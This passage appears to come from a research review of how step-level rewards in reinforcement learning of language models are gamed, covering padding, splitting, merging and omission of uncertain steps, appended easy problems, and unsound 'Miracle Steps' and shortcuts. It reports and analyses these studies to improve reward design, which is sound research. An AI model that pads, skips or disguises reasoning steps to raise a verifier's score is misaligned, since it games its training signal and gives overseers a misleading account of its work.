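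For the fraction problem, such a chain might read: call the numerator x; the denominator is 3x − 7; the denominator cannot be zero; so x is not 7/3; so x = 12. The first four lines are true, but none uses the ratio. This chain scores 4/5, while one that tries to use the ratio and miscopies it scores 2/5. If policies learn to make abrupt jumps because of this reward, their chains should contain several safe statements followed by a conclusion that those statements do not support.

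A policy might prefer such chains even on problems it often solves. Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn the plain prefix fraction, and an answer is right exactly when every step is. The full five-step chain, which solves the problem about half the time, then earns 0.679 on average. A chain of four safe lines, each with a 95% chance of acceptance, followed by a leap that is always wrong, earns 0.705 on average even though it never solves the problem.

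Chen and colleagues avoided this comparison by restricting step scores to all-wrong groups. But the difference is larger within those groups, where the full chain averages 0.373 and the chain with the leap averages 0.705. The average of 0.34 that Liu and colleagues found for real wrong answers is also low enough to allow such gains.

### How policy updates select for omission

The rollouts for a problem differ by chance, and some leave out the uncertain step. When one of these scores above its group's average, GRPO reinforces it. The policy can therefore learn to skip the step without knowing which steps it finds difficult or intending to hide them.

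In this example, the plain prefix fraction scores four wrong rollouts for the fraction problem. Two miscopy the ratio, one copies it correctly but makes an algebra mistake in the next line, and one leaves out the third line and goes wrong only at the end.

| Rollout | Prefix fraction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Miscopies the ratio in step 3 | 2/5 | −0.93 |
| Miscopies the ratio in step 3 | 2/5 | −0.93 |
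| Gets step 3 right, fails at step 4 | 3/5 | 0.42 |
| Leaves out step 3, fails at the last of four lines | 3/4 | 1.44 |

All four rollouts begin with the same two lines. Their advantages sum to zero, so the update has roughly no net effect on those lines. At the start of the third line, three rollouts write the uncertain step and one skips it. The advantages of those three sum to −1.44, so the update makes the policy more likely to skip the step. The rollout that got the step right receives less than a third as much reinforcement as the one that skipped it.

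A rollout that skips the step can still score lower than one that includes it. A five-line rollout that got the ratio right and failed only at the last line would have scored 4/5, slightly more than the one that skipped the step. Skipping scores higher on average because 40% of the attempts to write the step fail.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of selection mathematically. It sorts a policy's responses to a problem into recurring types and shows that GRPO makes a type more common when its normalised score is above average and rarer when it is below. The equations resemble those biologists use for competing species. When several types earn the same top reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually takes over. How a policy learns to avoid an uncertain step may therefore depend partly on which types of response were most common before training.

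The model covers one problem at a time. Omission would become a general habit only if the policy also carried it over to new problems and skipped the steps it tends to get wrong there. This is plausible, since the same parameters produce every chain and difficult steps may share features, but it does not follow from the arithmetic.

A model rewarded for factual accuracy can similarly leave out claims it might get wrong and fill its answer with safe ones. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model with GRPO to write long answers, and used web searches to check its claims. In an early experiment, they asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then padded the answer with many correct facts about immigration law.

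In a later test, they rewarded the model only for the share of its claims that the searches supported. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.1 per answer and supported ones rose from 23.5 to 30.0, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a small bonus for the number of supported claims lowered that rate to 36.9%, because the model added general statements that were less relevant to the question.

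Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also warn that rewarding accuracy alone shortens answers, although the number of supported claims rose in this test. The difference may come from their formula, which divides supported claims by total claims plus one. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 1/2 and an answer with ten scores 10/11.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) repeated the method and found irrelevant but supported claims in 36% of the biographies their model wrote. This is weaker evidence about the reward, because they ran only a tenth of the original training and the reward hardly changed. Another method they tested reduced long answers to a single word, but its training examples were also short, so the reward may not have been the only cause.

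### When the incentive disappears

Leaving out a necessary step can make a right answer less likely, and this loss may outweigh the gain in step reward. Suppose that every rollout earns 1 for a right answer plus λ times its prefix fraction. Omission raises the prefix fraction by 0.202 in the example, so it raises the expected reward only if the probability of a right answer falls by less than 0.202λ. With λ = 1, accuracy could drop from 49% to 29% before the expected reward fell. With λ = 0.1, a drop of just over two percentage points would remove the incentive.

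But a small λ does not stop GRPO from reinforcing omission when every answer in the group is wrong, because there are no right answers to lose and GRPO's normalisation cancels λ. Omission may be reinforced even when the group contains a right answer. If one of the two rollouts that miscopied the ratio had instead solved the problem and scored 1, the advantages would be 1.43 for the right answer, 0.29 for the omission, −0.40 for the rollout that failed at step four and −1.31 for the other rollout that miscopied the ratio. The update would reinforce the right answer most, but it would also reinforce the omission.

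*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a case where the outcome reward did not prevail. The researchers used GRPO and a process reward with a fixed weight to train a model to edit videos with software tools. After the 30th update, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The model kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. When the researchers instead reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, the model did about as well as one trained on outcomes alone on three types of task, and better on a fourth. The fixed-weight model failed to finish tasks rather than skipping a step in an argument, but it gave up outcome reward for process reward in the same way.

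A model can also omit a step without getting fewer answers right. Li and colleagues found that answers often form before they appear in the text, which suggests that the model may do the missing step internally. It may also guess the answer and check it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that a reward for answers is the same whether the model derived the answer or found it by searching. The paper conjectures that such rewards encourage models to guess and verify, but does not test this in training.

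The formula for the expected score is exact even when the verifier's judgments of different steps are not independent, as long as each pᵢ is the probability that the verifier accepts step i after accepting all the earlier ones. For example, it gives the right expected reward, (p + pq)/2, in Chen and colleagues' two-step model, where the second step depends on the first. The rules for merging and for certain padding also still hold, provided that the verifier judges a merged step by all its parts.

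Omitting a step can change how often the steps that depend on it succeed. To write 5x = 6x − 14, the policy has to use the ratio 2/5, whether or not it has written the ratio down. If it is equally likely to get the ratio right either way, the fourth line succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, and the four-line chain scores 0.714, the same as with merging. Omission still raises the score, but by much less than when later steps succeed just as often without the omitted step.

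The policy may well be less reliable when it skips writing a step down, since a model can use its written working as it continues. In the example, omission stops raising the score when reliability on the missing step falls from 60% to below about 52%, which brings the next line's acceptance probability under the threshold of 0.49. If the gap harms both remaining lines equally, each must keep an acceptance probability of at least 0.60 for omission to raise the score. This loss of reliability therefore discourages omission when later steps depend heavily on the missing one, as in a long calculation, and much less when the policy can do the step without writing it down or guess its result.

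An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that good written steps can help a model solve a problem. On 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, a model failed in all 32 attempts but reached the right answer at least once when it continued from the correct part of one of those attempts. But the model continued from each correct part 32 times, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts. Liu and colleagues also did not remove single steps from the middle of a chain, which would test the value of those steps directly.

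Finally, the policy might rarely leave out the step, and GRPO can reinforce only what it samples. If omission occurs in 1% of rollouts, about 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain an example, or about 77 groups in one pass through 1,000 problems. If it occurs in one rollout in 100,000, three passes would probably produce no examples, so the incentive to omit the step would have no effect. In the model of Rad and colleagues, a type of response that starts with zero probability never appears.

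If a behaviour does occur but is rare, training takes longer to make it common. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) proves a simple version of this for a policy trained by plain gradient ascent to choose between fixed options. An option's logit, the number that the policy converts into a probability, grows at a rate equal to the option's current probability times the margin by which its reward exceeds the average, so rare options grow slowly at first. GRPO's normalisation shortens the delay. According to the equations of Rad and colleagues, a type of rollout that always earns more than the alternative takes about 3.7 times as long to reach half of all rollouts if it starts at 1% as it does if it starts at 10%.

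Real training is less regular. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained policies in 325 runs on programming problems whose scoring had loopholes, and recorded when at least half the rollouts exploited them. Some policies that rarely exploited the loopholes at first reached that level quickly, while others that started with a higher rate took much longer. Sampling more rollouts per problem made policies reach it sooner, as did training on easy problems before hard ones.

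## How policies split, merge and drop steps during training

The arithmetic in the previous section identifies the edits that would raise a step reward. Training runs show which of these edits policies make.

### Who decides where a step ends

The software that divides the chain into steps determines what counts as a step. Rahman and colleagues count the text between a pair of step tags, while other researchers count lines or sentences. The policy itself writes the tags, line breaks and punctuation that separate the steps.

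Liu and colleagues list defining a single step as one of the challenges in training PRMs in their survey of reward models. Some methods they cover merge neighbouring steps before training the PRM, and another places step boundaries according to a model's confidence. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying sentences, line breaks and tags as ways to divide steps, with several kinds of process reward. None gave a useful learning signal on either of two datasets, for models of three sizes.

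### Four rewards in the ScalePRM experiments

ScalePRM provides the most detailed record of policies manipulating their steps. Rahman and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to check solutions without a reference answer. The version they mainly used, PRM-CoT, writes an explanation and a verdict for each step, then a verdict on the answer.

The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model. It first learned to put its steps in tags by imitating worked solutions to 113,000 problems. Rahman and colleagues then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 other problems, with 16 rollouts for each, and compared four ways of turning PRM-CoT's verdicts into a training signal:

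| Reward | How it works | Number of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-aware | 1 if the final verdict is "correct", otherwise 0 | Not reported | 41.1% |
| Step-augmented | 0.6 × final verdict + 0.4 × share of correct steps | Rose steadily | Lowest of the four |
| Selective advantage | Process-aware advantage, but set to zero for correct steps in below-average rollouts and wrong steps in above-average ones | Rose even more | 44.0% |
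| Global step-reward | 0.8 × process-aware advantage + 0.2 × an advantage from the individual steps | Fell to one | 41.2% |

Accuracy is averaged over three sets of test problems, and a policy rewarded for matching the reference answers reached 38%. The step counts for the last two rewards come from runs without "step penalties", while their accuracies presumably come from runs with them. Rahman and colleagues present these penalties as the remedy for both failures but never define them, so readers cannot tell whether the penalties would also discourage steps that a solution needs.

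The process-aware reward ignores the number of steps, but policies exploited it too. When Rahman and colleagues initially placed no restrictions on response format, the policy learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append a different one that it could solve. One response to a problem whose answer is 204 went on to multiply a small matrix by −1/2, and the PRM gave it the maximum score. The training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. The researchers then gave zero reward to any response with more than one answer or with text after the answer.

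### Splitting and repeating steps

Under the step-augmented reward, the training reward and the average number of steps rose together. Rahman and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about number bases, which the policy solved in 19 steps after 80 updates and in 39 steps after 270. The later solution uses several lines to restate what the notation means and to convert two numbers, each of which the earlier solution converted in one line.

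Both solutions reach the right answer, so the extra steps did not improve the final verdict. The longer solution also contains a false line, which lists 14 among the divisors of 56 greater than 16, although it discards the resulting case two lines later. A strict verifier would therefore give the longer solution 38/39 for its steps and the shorter one full marks. The example shows the splitting clearly, but the rising average is better evidence that the reward caused it.

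Splitting steps raises the reward when a solution contains an error. With one wrong step out of 19, the share of correct steps is 0.947, and with one out of 39 it is 0.974. This share has a weight of 0.4 in the reward, so the reward rises by only 0.011. But GRPO's normalisation enlarges that difference when all the rollouts in a group receive the same final verdict.

The selective advantage produced even longer chains. Rahman and colleagues explain that PRM-CoT struggles with long solutions and marks few of their steps as wrong, so the selection has little effect. Their formula suggests another reason, which is that steps marked correct can gain probability but never lose it directly, even if they contribute nothing. The formula removes the negative advantage of these steps in a failed rollout but keeps their positive advantage in a successful one. A long wrong solution in which the PRM finds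 few errors therefore receives almost no penalty.

Gao, Xu and colleagues had seen similar behaviour two years earlier, in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and rewarded it for right answers plus the PRM's score for each step. Because the step scores were summed rather than averaged, any step with a positive score raised the total.

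Responses grew longer and had more steps, and accuracy ended below that of a policy rewarded only for correct answers. In one response to a question about a number sequence, the policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps were an emoji or a single word. The word "nothing" scored 0.13, which still added to the total score of 146.

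Gao and colleagues confirmed the cause by editing correct solutions. Adding nonsense steps at the end, or repeating a step from the middle, raised the total far above that of the original. A length penalty didn't remove the advantage. They then tried two changes to the reward:

- **Clip** subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step scored 0.98 earns nothing and the word "nothing" costs 0.77.
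- **Delta** rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. The scores in between cancel when the differences are added up, so extra steps cannot raise the total without limit.

Both changes stabilised training for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Under Clip, no step can earn more than zero, so a policy gains nothing by adding padding steps. But a step that scores below the threshold earns a negative reward, so the policy can raise its total by leaving out steps it expects to score that low.

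### Steps that are correct but uninformative

Averaging or bounding the scores does not stop a policy from filling its chain with easy statements. Nie, Deng and colleagues (*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, 2026) trained small reasoning models to answer questions about a supplied text. A verifier checked whether the text supported each sentence of the chain. When the final answer was correct, each supported sentence earned 1 and each unsupported sentence earned −1. They report that policies responded by writing sentences that were correct but added no information.

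The redundancy penalty compares each sentence with the most similar earlier sentence. A sentence counts as redundant if the similarity exceeds 0.9 and the verifier has approved it. Its score then drops from 1 by 0.2 for each time the chain has returned to that earlier sentence, to a minimum of zero. The first restatement therefore still earns 0.8, while the fifth and later ones earn nothing. A separate penalty discourages repeated wording.

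Nie and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each part of the method removed in turn. The table shows averages over five question sets. An answer is faithful if a judge considers it supported by the text, and its accuracy is its overlap with the reference answer.

| Training | Faithful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.8% | 62.3% |
| Without the penalty for uninformative sentences | 77.9% | 61.1% |
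| Without the penalty for repeated wording | 74.1% | 54.7% |
| Without resampling from the point of the first unsupported sentence | 67.2% | 54.3% |

The penalty for uninformative sentences made the smallest difference, and on two of the five sets one of the two scores was slightly higher without it. Repeated wording lowered the scores more than uninformative sentences did. The scores measure the answers, so they do not show how many redundant sentences either penalty removed.

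Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) made a more exact measurement in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task where a program can compute the true quality of an explanation. The task has access rules that allow or block an action according to ten features of the situation. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain each decision by citing the features that determined it. The program's score falls when an explanation omits a relevant feature or includes an irrelevant one.

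They then trained the model on a flawed score that checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so citing extra features couldn't lower it. After 150 updates the flawed score was 0.94, while the exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation cited eight features when three were enough. Models trained on the exact score improved to 0.871 on average.

A developer who tracked only the number of words in the explanations would have missed the padding. In all ten replication runs, training on this flawed score ended with a lower exact score than training on the exact one. The difference varied in size and exceeded two standard errors in seven runs. Cited features are not steps in an argument, but this experiment isolates the cause better than the others do, because Arunkumar and colleagues knew precisely what the flawed verifier could not detect and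 the padding appeared there.

Padding also occurs outside reasoning tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns, without giving measurements, that web agents rewarded for individual actions keep filling in form fields and never submit the form. For factual answers, Amatya and colleagues found that the reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims. But these claims were about equally common across all the tested methods that gave long answers, so the reward may not have caused them.

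### Merging a solution into one step

In the ScalePRM experiments, the global step-reward had the opposite effect on the policy. It gives each correct step 1/K and each wrong step −1/K, where K is the number of steps in the chain. It then normalises these values across all the steps in the group, and each token receives the sum of the normalised values from its own step to the end.

Suppose a group contains two correct solutions to the fraction problem, one in five steps and the other with the same text in a single step. The five steps earn 0.2 each and the single step earns 1. The mean over all six steps is 0.333 and the standard deviation is 0.298, which gives these step advantages before the weight of 0.2:

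| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps | −2.24 | −1.79 | −1.34 | −0.89 | −0.45 |
| One step | 2.24 | | | | |

The final verdicts agree, so the process-aware part contributes nothing. The update makes every line of the five-step solution less probable, even though its mathematics is correct and identical to that of the other solution.

During training, the policy began to put entire solutions inside one pair of tags. PRM-CoT still divided the text into steps, but Rahman and colleagues found that it typically marked the first part correct and that the policy consistently received positive advantages. Merging therefore earned more reward here than in the prefix-fraction calculation, which assumed that a verifier judges a merged step by all its parts. A mistake later in the solution could leave the step reward unchanged.

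Cheng and colleagues saw chains shrink to a single step under another PRM-based reward. Formal proofs provide a weaker parallel. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes a model trained to write a proof in Lean after reasoning in ordinary language. Its proofs earned the reward on only 13.8% of one set of logic problems and 4.4% of another. The proofs that Lean accepted were usually a single command that bore little relation to the written reasoning, such as "simp", which applies many simplifications automatically. The model may have learned to merge its steps, or it may only have been able to get such short proofs right.

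### Longer steps and shorter chains

PRMs can also encourage merging through a bias toward longer steps. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened the steps of existing solutions by duplicating text or having a language model reword them at greater length. The meaning and correctness stayed the same, but the PRM consistently gave the longer versions higher scores.

This bias encourages longer steps, which a policy can produce by adding words or by merging several steps into one. When a PRM chose among 16 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter model, correcting for the bias raised accuracy over two sets of problems from 57.9% to 61.5% and cut the average length of the chosen solutions from 440 to 258. A simple length penalty raised accuracy only to 58.2%. These figures come from selecting among finished solutions, so they show which solutions the PRM scores highly but not how far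 a policy would adapt to those scores.

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) uses "length bias" differently, to mean a tendency of PRMs to give low scores to the later steps of a chain. It contains the closest thing so far to a report of policies skipping steps. The researchers trained URSA-8B, a model that solves mathematics problems with diagrams, in three runs. The first used plain GRPO with an outcome reward. The second added the average of the PRM's step scores to the outcome reward, and the third gave each step its own PRM score.

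Under both process rewards, responses became shorter and had fewer steps as training went on. Final accuracy on 500 test problems was lower than with plain GRPO. The researchers trace the shortening to the PRM's training data, in which steps after the first error almost always carry a negative label. The PRM therefore tended to score late steps low, and the policy shifted to what they call "more passive reasoning", relying on the given conditions and simple patterns.

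The second run is close to a test of the prefix fraction. A PRM that reproduced such labels perfectly would give 1 to every step before the first error and 0 to the error and every step after it, and the average of those scores is the prefix fraction. The reward would then be the outcome plus the prefix fraction at full weight. In the worked example, omitting steps increased this combined reward despite a large loss of accuracy.

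But the results do not establish that the policy skipped steps it was unsure of. It could also have produced fewer steps by merging some, stopping sooner, or dropping steps that the solution didn't need. And since omitting even a safe late step can raise the reward, the policy could have shortened its chains regardless of its uncertainty. Separating these explanations would require comparing chains from before and after training to identify which steps disappeared.

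During these runs, the PRM remained about as good at choosing the best of several rollouts and at spotting errors. A verifier can therefore pass the usual tests while a policy trained on its scores loses accuracy. *VeriGate* reports a similar result for rewards that use the minimum or product of the step scores. The PRM's scores rose during training, while the share of right answers stayed nearly flat. The rise in scores alone does not show what the policy changed.

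Research on factual answers offers a looser analogy to dropping steps. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a common failure in its experiments, in which models reduced their errors by giving very short or uninformative answers. In the factuality experiments by Chen and colleagues, the model instead padded its answers. Adding a reward for relevance kept most of the gain in accuracy and raised the rate at which a judge preferred the trained model's answers from 43.5% to 54.4%.

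No known published experiment shows that a policy trained on a prefix fraction drops the steps it is unsure of. A direct test would first measure how often the policy gets each step of a problem right. It would then train one copy on the prefix fraction and another on outcomes alone, and check whether the first copy more often leaves out the steps the policy tended to get wrong.

### How strong the evidence is for each behaviour

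| Behaviour | Best observation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Padding, including splitting | Step counts rose under several rewards and two training algorithms, and an exact score fell as irrelevant features accumulated | Strong |
| Merging | Chains collapsed to one step when the reward divided each step's credit by the number of steps | Strong for that reward, untested for the prefix fraction |
| Omission | Responses had fewer steps and accuracy was lower under two PRM rewards | Suggestive, since merging or early stopping could explain it |
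| Omission of uncertain steps in particular | None | Predicted by arithmetic only |

Part of this difference comes from what researchers can easily measure. Padding and merging change the number of steps, which software can count during training. To detect an omission, someone has to know which steps the conclusion needed, and a chain that leaves one out can look like a concise solution.

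## What counts as a jump in reasoning, and what else causes one

When a policy writes fewer steps, it may have left out a step that the conclusion depends on, or only an unnecessary one. It may also have been making jumps before training with step rewards began.

### Thought leaps

*Mind the Gap* (2025) formally defines thought leaps, its term for places where a chain of reasoning skips steps. The definition uses a completeness test, V, which takes two neighbouring steps and returns true if the move between them is sound and sufficiently detailed. The problem itself counts as step zero. A chain that reaches its answer contains a thought leap wherever V is false, and the missing steps are those that, once added, would make V true for every pair of neighbouring steps.

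This definition needs some changes to cover the jumps that a step reward might encourage. It compares only neighbouring steps, but a line can follow from one written much earlier. It also assumes that the chain reaches its answer, but a policy can jump to a wrong answer, and no valid steps could fill that gap. V is also false for an ordinary mistake, such as going from 5x = 6x − 14 to x = −14.

A step is a jump if it does not follow from the problem and the earlier lines by any single move the reader accepts, and the chain lacks lines that a valid argument would need at that point. Repairing a jump means adding those lines, whereas a slip can be repaired by correcting the line itself.

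The definition depends on which moves the reader accepts. A teacher might accept x = 14 straight after x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, while a pupil might want every line in between. Lean has fixed rules, but one of its commands can cover many lines of ordinary algebra. *Mind the Gap* gives no formula for V, so in practice its training data determine what counts as complete.

The researchers built these data by deleting steps from detailed solutions in the ScaleQuestMath collection. They used solutions with at least six steps, removing one or two steps from those with up to ten and one to three from longer ones. They always kept the last step, and they left about a fifth of the solutions intact so that a model could learn to recognize when nothing was missing. They trained CoT-Bridge, a 7-billion-parameter model that finds gaps and writes the missing steps, on 588,000 such examples.

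On test examples, 78% of the gaps CoT-Bridge reported were real, and it found 78% of the real ones. A general model ten times its size scored 34% on both measures. However, the researchers counted a gap as real wherever they had deleted a line, even if a mathematician could do without that line.

The researchers then used CoT-Bridge to fill gaps in two other sets of worked solutions, and trained two small models to imitate either the original solutions or the filled-in ones. Filling the gaps raised average accuracy on six sets of math problems by 1.4 to 5.9 percentage points. Some of this gain came simply from having more steps. In one of the four comparisons, inserting steps at random positions produced 1.8 of the 3.4 points gained. In the comparison with the largest gain, random insertion did better than gap filling on a set of olympiad problems.

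Removing steps from training solutions instead reduced accuracy by as much as 28%. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, a model that had first imitated filled-in solutions still outperformed one that had imitated the originals, 64.0% to 60.9%.

The researchers attribute the gaps to human experts, who leave out steps they find trivial. The researchers measured accuracy but not how often the trained models jumped. Still, a policy that imitates solutions with gaps will presumably leave gaps too, whatever reward it receives later.

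### Four ways to leave out a step

The fraction problem can illustrate four different cases. Each chain below begins by calling the numerator x and the denominator 3x − 7.

| Case | How the chain continues | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless compression | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5; so 5x = 6x − 14; so x = 14 | 0 = x − 14, which most readers can do without |
| Omitted step that the policy could have supplied | So 5x = 6x − 14; so x = 14 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, which the policy writes correctly when asked |
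| Omitted step that the policy gets wrong | So 2x = 3x − 7; so x = 7 | The equation with the ratio, which the policy has miscopied as 1/2 |
| Recalled answer | x/(3x − 7) = 1/2; so 2x = 3x − 7; so x = 14 | Any route to 14, since this algebra gives 7 |

The boundary between the first two cases depends on the reader, because someone good at algebra might not need to see the equation with the ratio. If the policy gets the ratio right in 60% of its rollouts, the same omission will fall under the second case in some rollouts, where it doesn't affect the answer, and under the third in others, where it makes the answer wrong.

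The recalled answer in the table is easy to spot because it contradicts the algebra before it. A chain that goes straight from the denominator to x = 14 is harder to classify, since the answer could come from memory or from algebra the model did not write down. Changing the numbers in the problem can help distinguish the two. If the ratio becomes 1/2, the right answer is 7, and a policy that still answers 14 is probably relying on memory.

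### Miracle Steps under outcome rewards

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with PPO and a plain outcome reward, then sorted its solutions of this kind into six types. They used an automatic analysis to propose the types, and four annotators reviewed them.

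| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero, which happens to be true | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests a rule for n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares it true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writes x = 1003, which is correct, after some confused working | 21 |
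| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the size of x | 15 |

A Miracle Step is a jump to the right answer or to a correct intermediate result. In one example, a model solves a wrong equation, gets −827, and gives the correct value of 73 in the next line. Some of the other types also leave out something the argument needs, such as a check that x is not zero, but the reader can see where the answer came from.

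In a larger sample that also included solutions from a model trained with a different reward, annotators judged that 304 of 859 correct answers (35%) rested on unsound reasoning. The share was 14% on MATH500, the easiest of the four sets, and 53% on olympiad problems.

Stronger models had the same problem less often. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems that the small model had solved only by unsound reasoning and gave them to four leading models of 2025. Annotators found unsound reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. They sometimes struggled to judge o4-mini's reasoning because it wrote so little, so its score may partly reflect how much explanation they wanted.

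Mang and colleagues tested how the small model reached answers it had not derived by having it answer without written reasoning and collecting 64 likely answers for each problem. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. It was among them for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of problems with other types of unsound solution. If the 83% figure is based on the 21 cases in the table, the difference is only about two standard errors.

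Mang and colleagues considered several explanations. The problems were probably hard enough to need reasoning, since the model got fewer than 20% of competition problems right on the first attempt even when it wrote out its reasoning. Blind guessing would also do much worse. AIME answers range from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. They suggest that the model had memorised some answers before reinforcement learning, but acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

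Some of the guesses look more like the result of a calculation. For a problem whose answer is 468, the paper lists 13 of the model's 64 candidates, and 12 of the 13 are multiples of 13. Memory of the answer alone would not produce this pattern, so the model may have worked out part of the solution without writing it down.

An outcome reward is the same whether the policy jumps to an answer or derives it in full. The policy in this study never received a step reward, so a jump alone is not evidence that a step reward caused it. The paper on PROF, a method that uses step scores to select rollouts for training, likewise reports that training on outcomes alone led a policy to skip derivations.

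### A reward for complete solutions

To discourage Miracle Steps, Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a mark out of ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem. The rubrics gave credit for checking preconditions and explaining how one step leads to the next, and had to be fair to any valid method. Gemini then marked sample solutions, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce its marks. This model marked the policy's rollouts during reinforcement learning.

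The marking model detected unsound solutions better than an existing PRM, with an F1 score of 0.69 against 0.38. F1 combines the share of a model's warnings that are right with the share of unsound solutions it finds. However, 17.6% of the solutions that received full marks were unsound.

The next table compares the number of unsound solutions of four types after training with each reward.

| Type | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
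|---|---|---|
| Miracle Steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

Mang and colleagues attribute the increase in the last row to longer chains, which leave more room for small mistakes. They also measured the share of 2024 AIME problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts was both correct and sound. It was 26.7% with the outcome reward and 62.6% with the rubric reward.

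The true fall in Miracle Steps may be smaller than reported. The counts exclude solutions that Gemini gave full marks, on the grounds that the rubric reward could not have corrected them. If the policy had learned to disguise a jump well enough to earn full marks, the table would omit it.

The AIME percentages may also be too high, because Gemini judged whether solutions were sound, and 1,024 attempts gave it many chances to make a mistake. It had approved 9 of the 304 solutions that annotators considered unsound. At that rate, if a policy reached the right answer to a problem by unsound reasoning 100 times, there would be a 95% chance that Gemini approved at least one of those solutions. This applies to both policies, so it casts more doubt on the exact percentages than on the improvement.

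### Shortcuts on science benchmarks

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* extends the evidence to newer models and to physics and chemistry. It counts a correct solution as a shortcut if the model guesses, searches or relies on memory at an essential step that the problem required it to derive. The researchers used a panel of three language models to find shortcuts. They tuned and tested the panel on 300 solutions labelled by experts.

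The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On the two harder groups, the share of correct answers it flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model.

Many of these shortcuts are jumps. One model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope, got stuck on the forces, and wrote that it recalled the shape as a "known fact". Another had to identify a thallium salt from its metal content of 81%. It recalled thallium sulfate and checked that its metal content matched, but didn't do the calculation for other salts.

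Other shortcuts omit no steps. To find six consecutive primes with a given product, one model estimated their size from the sixth root of the product and tested nearby numbers. A reader can follow every step, and the researchers object only that the model searched for the primes when it should have used number theory.

The count of shortcuts, like that of thought leaps, depends on the reader. Two of the language models flagged about 26% of the same 300 solutions, and the third flagged 46%. The researchers describe the panel's rates as lower bounds because it missed 39% of the shortcuts experts found. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions experts considered free of shortcuts. If both error rates applied everywhere, the panel's rate would be too high whenever the true share of shortcuts was below about 30%.

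To test whether models could supply the missing derivations, the researchers also told three models not to take shortcuts and allowed them to decline problems. Under the strictest instructions, the share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. Correct answers without shortcuts also fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so the models mostly could not derive what they had been guessing. On competition mathematics, a different version of the instructions raised correct answers without shortcuts from 51.9% to 56.2%, which suggests that the models could supply some of the skipped derivations there.

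The researchers conjecture that outcome rewards encourage these shortcuts, but this remains untested, and they name a controlled training experiment as the natural next step. Their comparison of model versions does not settle the question because the results are mixed and developers may have changed many things between versions. Shortcuts fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but rose from 20.4% to 35.2% between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

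### Models trained to skip steps

Researchers have also deliberately taught models to skip steps. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, trained two small models on equations written in unfamiliar symbols, on addition, and on following a list of turns to find the final direction. One of their examples solves A × B × x × C − D/F = 0 in two steps instead of four, going from A × B × x × C = D/F straight to x = D/F/C/A/B. The missing lines only divide by one letter at a time, so leaving them out is harmless.

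Researchers first trained a model to solve problems in a stated number of steps, then asked it to use one or two fewer. They kept the shorter solutions that reached the right answer, mixed them with the full solutions, and trained the model again. When they first asked for one step fewer on equation problems, only 8% of the answers were right. After further rounds, the figure rose above 90%.

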